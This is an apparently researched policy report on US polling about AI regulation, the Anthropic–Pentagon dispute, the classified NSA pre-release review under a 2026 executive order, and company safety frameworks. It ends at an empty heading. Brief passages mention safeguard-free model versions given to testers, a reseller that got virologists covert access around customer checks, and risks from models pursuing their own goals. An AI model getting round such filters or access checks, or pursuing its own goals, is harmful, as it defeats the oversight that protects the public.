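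The institute polled likely voters, and younger people vote less, so a sample of all adults might have produced a smaller lead for required review. Only 50 percent of the institute's respondents aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent overall. But Annenberg's youngest respondents were at least as likely as its oldest to say the government had done too little, so young adults may doubt this form of regulation rather than regulation in general.

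The preference for government over companies doesn't seem to come from who sponsored the surveys or how they recruited respondents. Verasight doesn't campaign on AI and recruits partly at random, and its respondents chose government over companies to have the final say by about three to one. The Special Competitive Studies Project would have had more reason to welcome a preference for faster AI development, yet its survey with Gallup found overwhelming support for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's influence is easier to see in the size of its results. Support for federal oversight in its poll ranged from 59 to 78 percent, and the highest figure came from a choice between mandatory safeguards and no regulation at all.

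### What holds across the wordings

Few Americans want AI companies to set their own rules and judge their own compliance, however pollsters describe the alternative. Only 16 percent of Gallup's respondents wanted each company to write its own rules, and 24 percent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred company-led standards. The industry did best in Fathom's survey, where 35 percent would leave decisions to companies and 53 percent would share them more widely. Independent experts get strong support whenever they are an option. Majorities of both parties want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly.

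The government's lead over companies that act together is much less secure. It was one point in Gallup's survey. It was 38 points in the AI Policy Institute's, but that survey compared the government with companies that grade themselves. None of these surveys asked people to choose between a federal regulator and a shared industry code checked by outside experts. There is also no stable majority for having government officials run the tests themselves, which 48 percent wanted in Gallup's survey and 59 percent supported in the institute's. When people have to weigh strict rules against a Chinese lead in AI, support for regulation falls below half and many can't decide.

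## Trust in government and companies, and support for companies that refuse the military

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it will do so effectively. In March 2026, 74 percent told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A month earlier, 67 percent told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both samples represent the same public, at least 41 percent of adults hold both views.

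People can believe that the government should handle AI threats to national security and still doubt that it will do so well. Most people also have little confidence in AI companies, so the companies are not an obvious alternative for those who doubt the government.

Some people lack confidence in the government because they want regulation. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Utah teacher complained to the Associated Press that the president would let AI companies "do whatever they want". Others may think that officials don't understand the technology or will regulate it too heavily. Pew's question doesn't separate these groups, so the 67 percent figure doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

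### Confidence changed with the presidency

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults with responses from 2024. The table shows the shares who had "not too much" confidence or none. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
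| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government in 2024, under a Democratic president, but by 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats were 13 points more likely to lack it. The parties switched places early in Trump's term. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats told Pew they had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. Pew worded its question differently, so the order of the parties can be compared with the table but the percentages can't.

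People evidently have more confidence in a government that their own party runs, but partisanship can't fully explain the distrust. Even with a president from their own party in office, 54 percent of Democrats in 2024 and 61 percent of Republicans in 2026 lacked confidence. Much of the distrust would probably remain whichever party won an election.

The figure for companies stayed at 59 percent because Democrats' falling confidence offset Republicans' rising confidence. Democrats may associate the companies with an administration that has resisted slowing AI down, although Pew didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

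The reversal is compatible with the small party differences in Gallup's 2024 survey, which asked who was responsible, not whom people trusted. An arrangement that depends on the judgment of the president's appointees is likely to lose one party's confidence whenever the presidency passes to the other party.

### The president, the parties, the military and big tech

President Trump's ratings on AI are poor, but the Democrats have gained little from them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Thirty-one percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 67 percent disapproved, according to Fortune. When asked which party would do a better job, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said they could trust neither.

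In the same survey, about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. But adults agreed very little on who could achieve this. The goal is also broad, since "human control" could mean that a general approves every strike or that an engineer can always switch a model off.

People can distrust the present government and still trust a future public body. Navigator Research let people pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI, and 33 percent included a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Many more, 48 percent, chose independent experts. AI companies and an international organization each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

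Trust in the military also depends on the task. In a November survey by the Reagan Foundation (2025), 54 percent of respondents had a great deal of confidence in the military's ability to keep the country safe, but only 29 percent had as much confidence in its ability to prevent a cyberattack. Cyberattacks are among the clearest AI threats today, so general respect for the military may not extend to confidence in its handling of AI threats.

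A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in June 2026 asked whether big government or big tech was the greater threat to the country's future. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 percent chose big tech and 47 percent big government. In 2019, 58 percent chose government and 35 percent tech. Big tech's five-point lead could be due to chance, but the 28-point swing since 2019 is too large for chance to explain.

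Republicans and independents were about evenly split, and very conservative voters were more afraid of big government by 11 points. The question covered technology companies in general, so anger about social media or data centers could have contributed to the results as much as fear of AI. With 47 percent still more afraid of government, there is a large constituency for limits on both government and technology companies.

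### Support for a company's right to refuse

Few people trust AI companies, but many support a company that refuses the military. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which would not let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department excluded the company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

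On February 25, 2026, while the department was still threatening Anthropic, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 67 percent said technology companies are responsible for limiting what customers may do with their products, even against the government's wishes. The share was similar among Democrats (73 percent) and Republicans (65 percent).

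Support was lower when respondents had to weigh the military's needs. Fifty-three percent would allow AI companies to restrict how their technology is used, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 percent would require companies to give the military full access to ensure national security. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats supported allowing restrictions, but only 43 percent of Republicans did. Many Republicans therefore seem to accept that companies have a duty to set limits, except when those limits would deny something to the armed forces.

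The examples in that question probably increased support for the companies, because both uses are themselves unpopular. In the same survey, 54 percent called mass surveillance with AI too dangerous, while 30 percent thought it necessary for safety, and only 21 percent favored developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. A company that refused to help shoot down incoming missiles would surely get less support.

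Morning Consult also asked about using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply. Forty-five percent opposed this, 35 percent supported it and 20 percent were unsure. The parties split on this question, with Democrats opposed by 57 to 28 percent and Republicans in favor by 54 to 29 percent.

The three results fit the distinction between companies' responsibility, their authority, and the government's power to compel them. Two-thirds of respondents thought companies had a responsibility to set limits, about half would give them the authority to set them against the military's wishes, and slightly fewer objected to the government forcing them to give way. The exact size of each drop means little, because people tend to agree with a statement that offers no alternative.

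People can also support a company's refusal without trusting the company. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics review board came first with only 22 percent. The military and AI companies had 14 percent each, and 25 percent were not sure. At least 39 percent of respondents therefore supported a company's right to restrict military use but did not trust AI companies most.

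### How much people knew about the dispute

Fifty-six percent of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. Thirty percent had no opinion on supply chain risk designations, in which the government declares that a supplier endangers national security. The department later used this designation against Anthropic.

In Morning Consult's memo, 50 percent of people aware of the dispute said penalizing Anthropic would be government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent, and 35 percent said it would be necessary for national security. The memo's summary list gives the figures as 47 and 29 percent, without mentioning awareness. The summary probably covers all respondents, since people who know nothing of a dispute are less likely to take a side. If the memo's text is correct, ITIF's press release is wrong to attribute the 50 percent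 figure to "Americans" in general.

Either way, more people called a penalty overreach than called it necessary. Republicans who knew about the dispute were closely divided, with 44 percent calling a penalty necessary and 39 percent calling it overreach. All respondents were judging a threatened penalty, because the department had not yet designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The result therefore doesn't measure what people thought of the penalty that followed.

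### Polls from March 2026 and later

Pollsters asked about the subject again within two weeks. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist on whether companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their AI tools. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes a survey that asked 1,541 registered voters which side they agreed with. The question summarized each side's position and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In the table below, each pair of figures gives support for the company first, then support for the military or the government.

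| Poll and question | Dates (2026) | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult: let companies restrict use, or require full access | February 25 | 53–29 | 58 for restrictions | 43 for restrictions |
| YouGov: let companies restrict use, or let the military use tools as it wants | March 6–9 | 44–25 | 64–10 | 24–47 |
| Change Research: agree with Anthropic or with Hegseth | March 8–12 | 47–31 | 78–4 | 14–62 |

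The company's side led by 16 to 24 points in each poll, but had a majority only in the first. The party gap was much wider in March. Republicans may have rallied to the administration after it punished Anthropic and the company sued. But the questions also changed, and a voter who favors limits on surveillance may answer differently when the choice is between a company and a Republican defense secretary.

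Change Research also asked what should happen in general when a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent said the company should decide, 17 percent said the military should be able to use any important American technology, and 23 percent wanted the two to compromise. Offering a compromise reduced support for both sides, which suggests that a two-way choice makes opinion look firmer than it is. In the Anthropic dispute, even voters from military families favored the company, by 44 to 35 percent.

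Two advocacy groups commissioned polls in the same week. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 2,200 adults were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (Demand Progress, 2026) reports that 53 percent of 1,251 likely voters said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations.

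People's actions also provide some evidence. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent overnight after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Without the number of users involved, it's hard to know whether this was a mass protest or a protest by a committed minority.

A later survey by the research company EMI-RS (2026) asked about AI firms working with the government on national security or defense technology in general, without mentioning Anthropic's two conditions. Thirty-one percent were in favor, 32 percent opposed and 37 percent neutral. Among Republicans, 47 percent were in favor and 19 percent opposed. The overall figures are uncertain because support ranged from 22 to 42 percent depending on which company's panel the respondents came from, and EMI-RS did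 not publish the sample size.

### Protection from threats and limits on the government

These answers seem at first to conflict with the wish for government leadership. In late 2024, 62 percent of adults held the government mainly responsible for reducing national security threats from AI, yet in 2026, 53 percent would let companies withhold technology from the military. If opinion did not change in between, at least 15 percent of adults hold both views, and the real share is probably far higher.

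The two views are compatible if people distinguish between protection against threats and control over the government's own use of AI. In Morning Consult's survey, 53 percent were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the United States, and the same share were very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Someone with both concerns has good reason to want a government that can defend strongly against foreign attackers but is limited in how it uses AI at home.

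The best evidence for this separation is a Demand Progress poll, because it asked about the same government power used for two different purposes. Fifty-three percent opposed compelling companies to give access for military operations, and 66 percent, including 52 percent of Republicans, opposed it for analyzing citizens' personal data. General dislike of government or sympathy for companies would not produce that 13-point difference. Demand Progress campaigns against surveillance, but any slant in its sample would affect both answers.

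Attitudes to surveillance also seem to depend on who is being watched. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45 percent favored the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44 percent opposed it. Those results were much more favorable than Morning Consult's for mass surveillance, though the phrase "security purposes" presumably reassured some people.

Another possibility is that people support whichever side is more cautious. Those who gave the government the final say on safety in Verasight's poll probably imagined a company in a hurry and an official trying to slow it down. In Anthropic's dispute, the company urged restraint, and the public moved to its side. This explanation also removes the contradiction, and the polls can't rule it out. A new poll could test it by asking about a company that refused to help defend power grids against foreign hackers. If people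 only wanted caution, many would still support the company.

Opposition to the current administration also explains part of the result. Democrats had less confidence in AI companies than Republicans did in Pew's survey, but they were far more likely to support Anthropic, so trust in the company seems an unlikely reason for their support. Some of them might well change sides under a Democratic president, just as the parties switched sides on confidence in regulation.

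Views on the limits themselves are much less partisan. In Morning Consult's survey, 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Seventy-four percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans said that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The parties mainly disagree about whether a private company should enforce such limits against the government.

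Protection can't always be separated from the government's own use of AI, however. An autonomous weapon that defends a base from enemy drones involves both, as does a program that searches Americans' messages for foreign agents. Gallup found majority support for developing autonomous weapons only if other countries did so first. When protection and government use overlap, a company's refusal could weaken the protection that people expect from the government. One Republican told Change Research that a company with a defense contract doesn't "get to dictate foreign policy", and many people who dislike mass surveillance could agree.

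Most of the polls let respondents side only with the company or the military, but some respondents wanted a role for the courts or Congress. Forty-six percent of Morning Consult's sample wanted the government to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant, which would leave the decision to a court. Several of the voters who answered "something else" in Change Research's survey called for Congress to set the rules.

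Commentators with different sympathies agree that the law should determine how the military can use AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, argue that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions and shouldn't rely on a company to act in its interest. Daniel Castro of ITIF wants the military's needs debated openly and written into law rather than settled in standoffs between the Pentagon and individual firms. The Pentagon had asked to use AI for any lawful purpose, so if the law had banned the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, the request would not have covered them.

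## How federal agencies test models before release

No federal law specifically requires an AI company to let the government test a model before release. Companies submit models anyway, and they can do so in two ways. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump also ordered a classified process, with the NSA at its center, for models that may be unusually good at hacking.

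### CAISI's agreements and tests

CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST.

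Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The testers need to know whether the model could write an attack program, and with its safeguards in place it might simply refuse. NIST describes the tests only broadly, as covering capabilities and risks related to national security, but the membership of the interagency group that advises on them suggests an interest in nuclear and biological dangers as well as hacking. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group includes experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

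The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. CAISI has, however, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, and reported significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's software.

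### Who decides under the June order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, addresses only dangerous cyber capabilities. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus spread faster but was mediocre at hacking. Only CAISI's agreements would provide for testing such a model.

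The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security are jointly responsible for designing the classified tests. War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. The three departments must consult several others, including the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order doesn't mention CAISI itself.

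The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. It says the three departments "determine the threshold", but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could refer to the threshold itself or to the verdict on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and criticizes the order for letting one official set and apply the standard without any outside check. On the narrower reading, the departments agree on a threshold and the director decides which models pass it. On either reading, the director must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's cybersecurity adviser), the science adviser and CISA, but doesn't need their consent.

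The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA. The most likely reason is that judging a model's hacking skill requires comparing it with the best human attackers, and the NSA knows more about their abilities than any civilian agency does. Much of this knowledge is secret, and so are the tests. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that some secrecy may be unavoidable, because detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems.

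But the NSA is also a customer. It already uses a version of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Under the order, the government can get early access only to covered models, so an agency that wants to use the best models has a reason to set a low threshold for coverage.

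Developers can't opt out of the designation itself. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA uses "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" and that developers have a choice only about handing over access. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model passed the threshold.

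### Thirty days and the trusted partners

Under the order, if the developer agrees, the government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The public might get the model weeks or months after that. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describes the 30 days as a period before public release.

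Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week. The order doesn't require the agencies to finish their tests in that time or the developer to wait for the results. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, notes that the developer and the government could agree to extend the government's access. It also says they might never release a covered model broadly and instead keep it among themselves and a few partners.

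"Access" could mean that officials use the model over the internet while it runs on the company's computers, or that they run a copy on government computers. A copy would let them test the model on classified networks, but would also give foreign spies a second place from which to steal it. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models. The order calls for protections against leaks, hackers and disloyal insiders.

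The developer and the government jointly choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so they can repair their systems. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which hints at who the partners might be. But the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, with good reason, since a company with early access gains an advantage over its competitors as well as hackers.

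The order bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law, and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. A company that thought officials had violated the clause could not sue under the order, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

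### The version postponed in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in front of technology executives on May 21, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had all spoken with the president since the previous evening. One source said Sacks "hated" the order. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, also credits Sacks and Zuckerberg with a key role in the lobbying. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

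The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, and the opponents succeeded partly because they had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, according to Semafor.

The versions differ most clearly in how long the government would have access to models. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the May draft reportedly asked developers to share covered models for up to 90 days. This review was probably voluntary, although The Next Web describes it as mandatory. Axios called the draft's program voluntary, Semafor reported that it would have created no official licensing regime, and Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a voluntary framework before the signing fell through. The opponents therefore seem to have won a shorter review rather than a change from mandatory to voluntary review.

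Not all the doubts about the May version led to changes. An industry source told Axios that 90 days of government access might keep companies from sharing a model with allied countries for their own safety tests. A shorter period makes this less of a problem. The same source asked what expertise the Treasury had in software flaws, but the signed order still puts it in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and repairing them. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, attributes the department's role to concern about attacks on banks and to the Treasury secretary's own contacts with AI developers.

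### The framework since August

The order gave officials until August 1 to design a framework for how developers would take part. They met the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. The tests and the threshold are classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is unclassified, but a White House official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

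Officials presented the framework to companies on August 4. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported two days after the meeting that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology found no participant who had publicly described a final agreement. There is no official list of members, but the largest developers at least know the rules, and most of them probably take part.

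Semafor points out that a developer that hasn't been briefed might have to decide whether to join a program without having read its terms. Allied governments don't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Keeping attackers from learning about the tests doesn't obviously require withholding the rules on confidentiality or on choosing partners, and the White House has not given a public reason for doing so.

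One rule that did become known excludes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, from the program. The White House told major developers about it in August, Defense One reports. The exclusion leaves a large gap because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. If somebody discovers a danger after release, a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but it can't take back copies of an open-weight model.

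The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with frontier developers but named none of them, and didn't disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Some of the access the NSA wants is for everyday work rather than testing, because a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Kosiba's comments therefore don't establish that the early-access program was running.

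CAISI's role has shrunk since May, when the Commerce Department described it as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the order gave the central decision on hacking skills to the NSA. Reports then emerged that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published results help outside researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. It is unclear whether CAISI has resumed publishing.

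The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, and sued to obtain them on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury Departments and two White House offices. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argues that officials are applying the framework "pursuant to unknown legal authorities".

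The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models it covers. The White House does not appear to have released it in November or early December. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate document, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary accord on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight.

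### One model from training to release

Suppose that in January a company finishes training a model that finds software flaws. The company plans to give the model to some banks and hospitals on March 1 and to the public in April.

An AI company that has an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can send it a version of a model without safeguards as soon as the company likes. CAISI's testers test whatever abilities worry them, including ones unrelated to hacking, and tell the company what they found. The company can then make changes before releasing the model.

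Separately, the company can ask the government whether the model counts as covered, even during training. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA director decides after consulting the other offices. If the model isn't covered, the company has nothing more to do under the order.

If the answer is yes, the company can give the government access from January 30, which is 30 days before the banks and hospitals are due to receive the model. During that time, officials can look for flaws in government systems that the model might expose. They also discuss the list of partners with the company and might suggest adding an electric utility. On March 1, the partners get the model and start repairing their software. The order sets no date for the public release, so the April date remains the company's decision.

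The company could also decline to take part. It would miss out on the government's help and perhaps some goodwill, but the order doesn't fine companies for refusing or ban them from releasing the model. Officials could test the model like any other customer once it was on sale, but by then attackers might be using it too. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by a major developer as a possible gap in the order's coverage, along with a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the dangers.

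The tests decide whether a model is covered, but the order doesn't set a result that a model must achieve before release. If officials found that a model could break into hospital networks on its own, they could warn the hospitals and ask the company to delay the release. The company could agree, add safeguards and resubmit the model. If it refused, officials would have to look for a power outside the order.

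On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the public lost access to them. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and later lifted the restrictions. If officials asked a company to delay a release, it would surely remember those restrictions.

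### Whether this amounts to a license

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the program is voluntary "in name only". Conner reasons that the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when it may be released to the public, and that an agency with those powers is issuing licenses, even if it doesn't call them that. According to Conner, no single step created this system, which came about because the government punished one company and the others took note.

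The main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It had planned to open the model to everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

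People who usually want less regulation have similar worries. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout welcomes the order's rejection of licensing but warns that secret tests and official verdicts could still become an informal barrier to release. Stout thinks this would favor established companies and give later administrations too much leverage over developers. Lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq expect participation to be close to mandatory in practice because a company that stays out risks damaging its reputation and drawing unwelcome attention from national security officials.

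Under the order, though, a developer can still legally release a model that no official has seen, so the framework is not a licensing requirement. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the order the same way. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" for a president acting without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making companies submit models. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make review mandatory.

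The events of June and July are also weaker evidence about the framework than they seem, because they happened before officials had finished it. The restrictions on Anthropic came from export law. They temporarily cut off even parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, which looks more like improvisation than a settled licensing system. OpenAI may have accepted a limited launch because it feared similar restrictions, but it had supported the May order and may have been willing to cooperate anyway. In July Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which shows that companies take part but not whether they feel free to refuse.

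The order cannot stop a release, but the administration has already used export controls to take a model off the market. A company with billions of dollars at stake will find it hard to ignore a request from the same officials. The strength of this implied threat depends on whether the export controls would survive a court challenge and whether the administration is willing to use them again.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the lack of rules. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would know what standard it had to meet and how to appeal if an official said no. Under the present system, a developer that turns down a request knows neither, and may not find out the consequences of refusing until after the release.

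## What AI companies decide on their own

AI companies make most security decisions about their models without a government order. They choose who may use a model, when to release it, how fast to train the next one, and what to tell outsiders after an accident.

Several times in 2026, companies used this freedom to hold back a model. They also used it to rewrite their own safety policies and keep evidence about their models from the public.

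### How a safety framework works

Anthropic has had a voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026.

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI matters for national security because a model that helps build its successors could bring new hacking or weapons skills before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic defines the threshold as AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company clarified that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, presumably because people who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

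Testing for this is difficult. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests have "saturated": models now do so well on them that a high score reveals little. In February, Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The decision therefore depends largely on the judgment of the company's staff.

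Until February, when a model crossed the research threshold, Anthropic had to make a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Since then, Anthropic has published a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models.

The safeguards against biological and chemical weapons are more concrete. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers: checks on users, AI filters that screen questions and answers in real time, later analysis of conversations, and quick repairs when somebody finds a way around the filters. These can fail too. In August the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, and its earlier risk rating proved too favorable.

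Under Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. The board of directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In April 2026 the company gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, but this right does not include the power to stop a release.

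Anthropic often changes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and four versions took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. The first policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses the company of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The April version clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

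In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the testing interval to six months. It reasonably argued that rushing tests makes them worse. But a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule without outside approval.

Safety frameworks are no longer purely private documents. GovAI notes that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

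### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to approved organizations since April 2026, two months before President Trump's order introduced early access for "trusted partners". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two current products share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

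A security firm can therefore use Mythos to find flaws in a hospital's software, while the public gets a version that should refuse to help exploit such flaws. The restriction costs Anthropic sales, and Amodei lists delaying Mythos among the company's commercially costly safety decisions.

However, the restriction works only as well as the company's checks on its customers. The reseller that gave virologists covert access to Claude in May got around a simpler version of the same check. Anthropic also decides which defenders get the stronger tool. A firm it turns down can complain but has no regulator to appeal to.

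### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

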